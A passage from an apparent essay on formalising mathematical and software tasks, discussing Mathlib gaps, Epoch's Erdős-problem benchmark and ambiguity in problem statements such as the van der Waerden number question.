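The most important feature is how long the statement is compared with the solution. Erdős problem 1 fits on one line, but its solution took a frontier model more than a day. In the six-matrix exercise, the statement and solution are about the same length. For software, the comparison is between the specification and the program. A sorting function needs a two-line postcondition however complicated the algorithm is, but a program that follows a company's invoicing rules may need a specification as long as its code, because the rules are most of the program.

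A reviewer of a formal statement also has to check every definition it uses that nobody has checked yet. One of Lee and colleagues' exercises is about the Frobenius group of order 20, which Mathlib didn't contain. They had to define it themselves, so a reviewer has to check that definition as well as the one-line theorem. Another series of exercises constructs a regular 17-sided polygon with straightedge and compass, and defining such constructions properly would take considerable work. All six translation systems they tested failed on the same 60 exercises, 39 of which came from the later chapters, 10 to 18, where Mathlib has more gaps.

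Epoch's benchmark leaves out most of this difficulty by design. A problem qualifies only if it can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Erdős's questions about whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane suit this unusually well, so the benchmark is weak evidence about mathematics in general. Gaps in Mathlib can also cause false rejects even when the conversion is perfect, because a model whose correct argument relies on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib has to prove that theorem too. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability for this reason.

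The third feature is whether the request is complete. If it has several reasonable meanings, even a perfect translator has to guess which one was meant. Erdős problem 138 is about the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers 1 to N with two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. *h1* reports a proof of one version, that W(k)/2ᵏ grows without limit. Epoch's benchmark uses a harder version, that the k-th root of W(k) grows without limit. If W(k) were k · 2ᵏ, only the first version would hold, because the k-th root would approach 2.

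Bloom could decide which version the benchmark should use because he was choosing a question for other people to answer. Where a problem contained several questions, he took the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Someone converting a customer's request doesn't have that freedom, and a model doing the conversion may not detect the choice, as GPT-6 Astra usually didn't when Feng and colleagues withheld context. For such tasks, the easiest way to improve the conversion is to ask the customer what they want before writing the specification.
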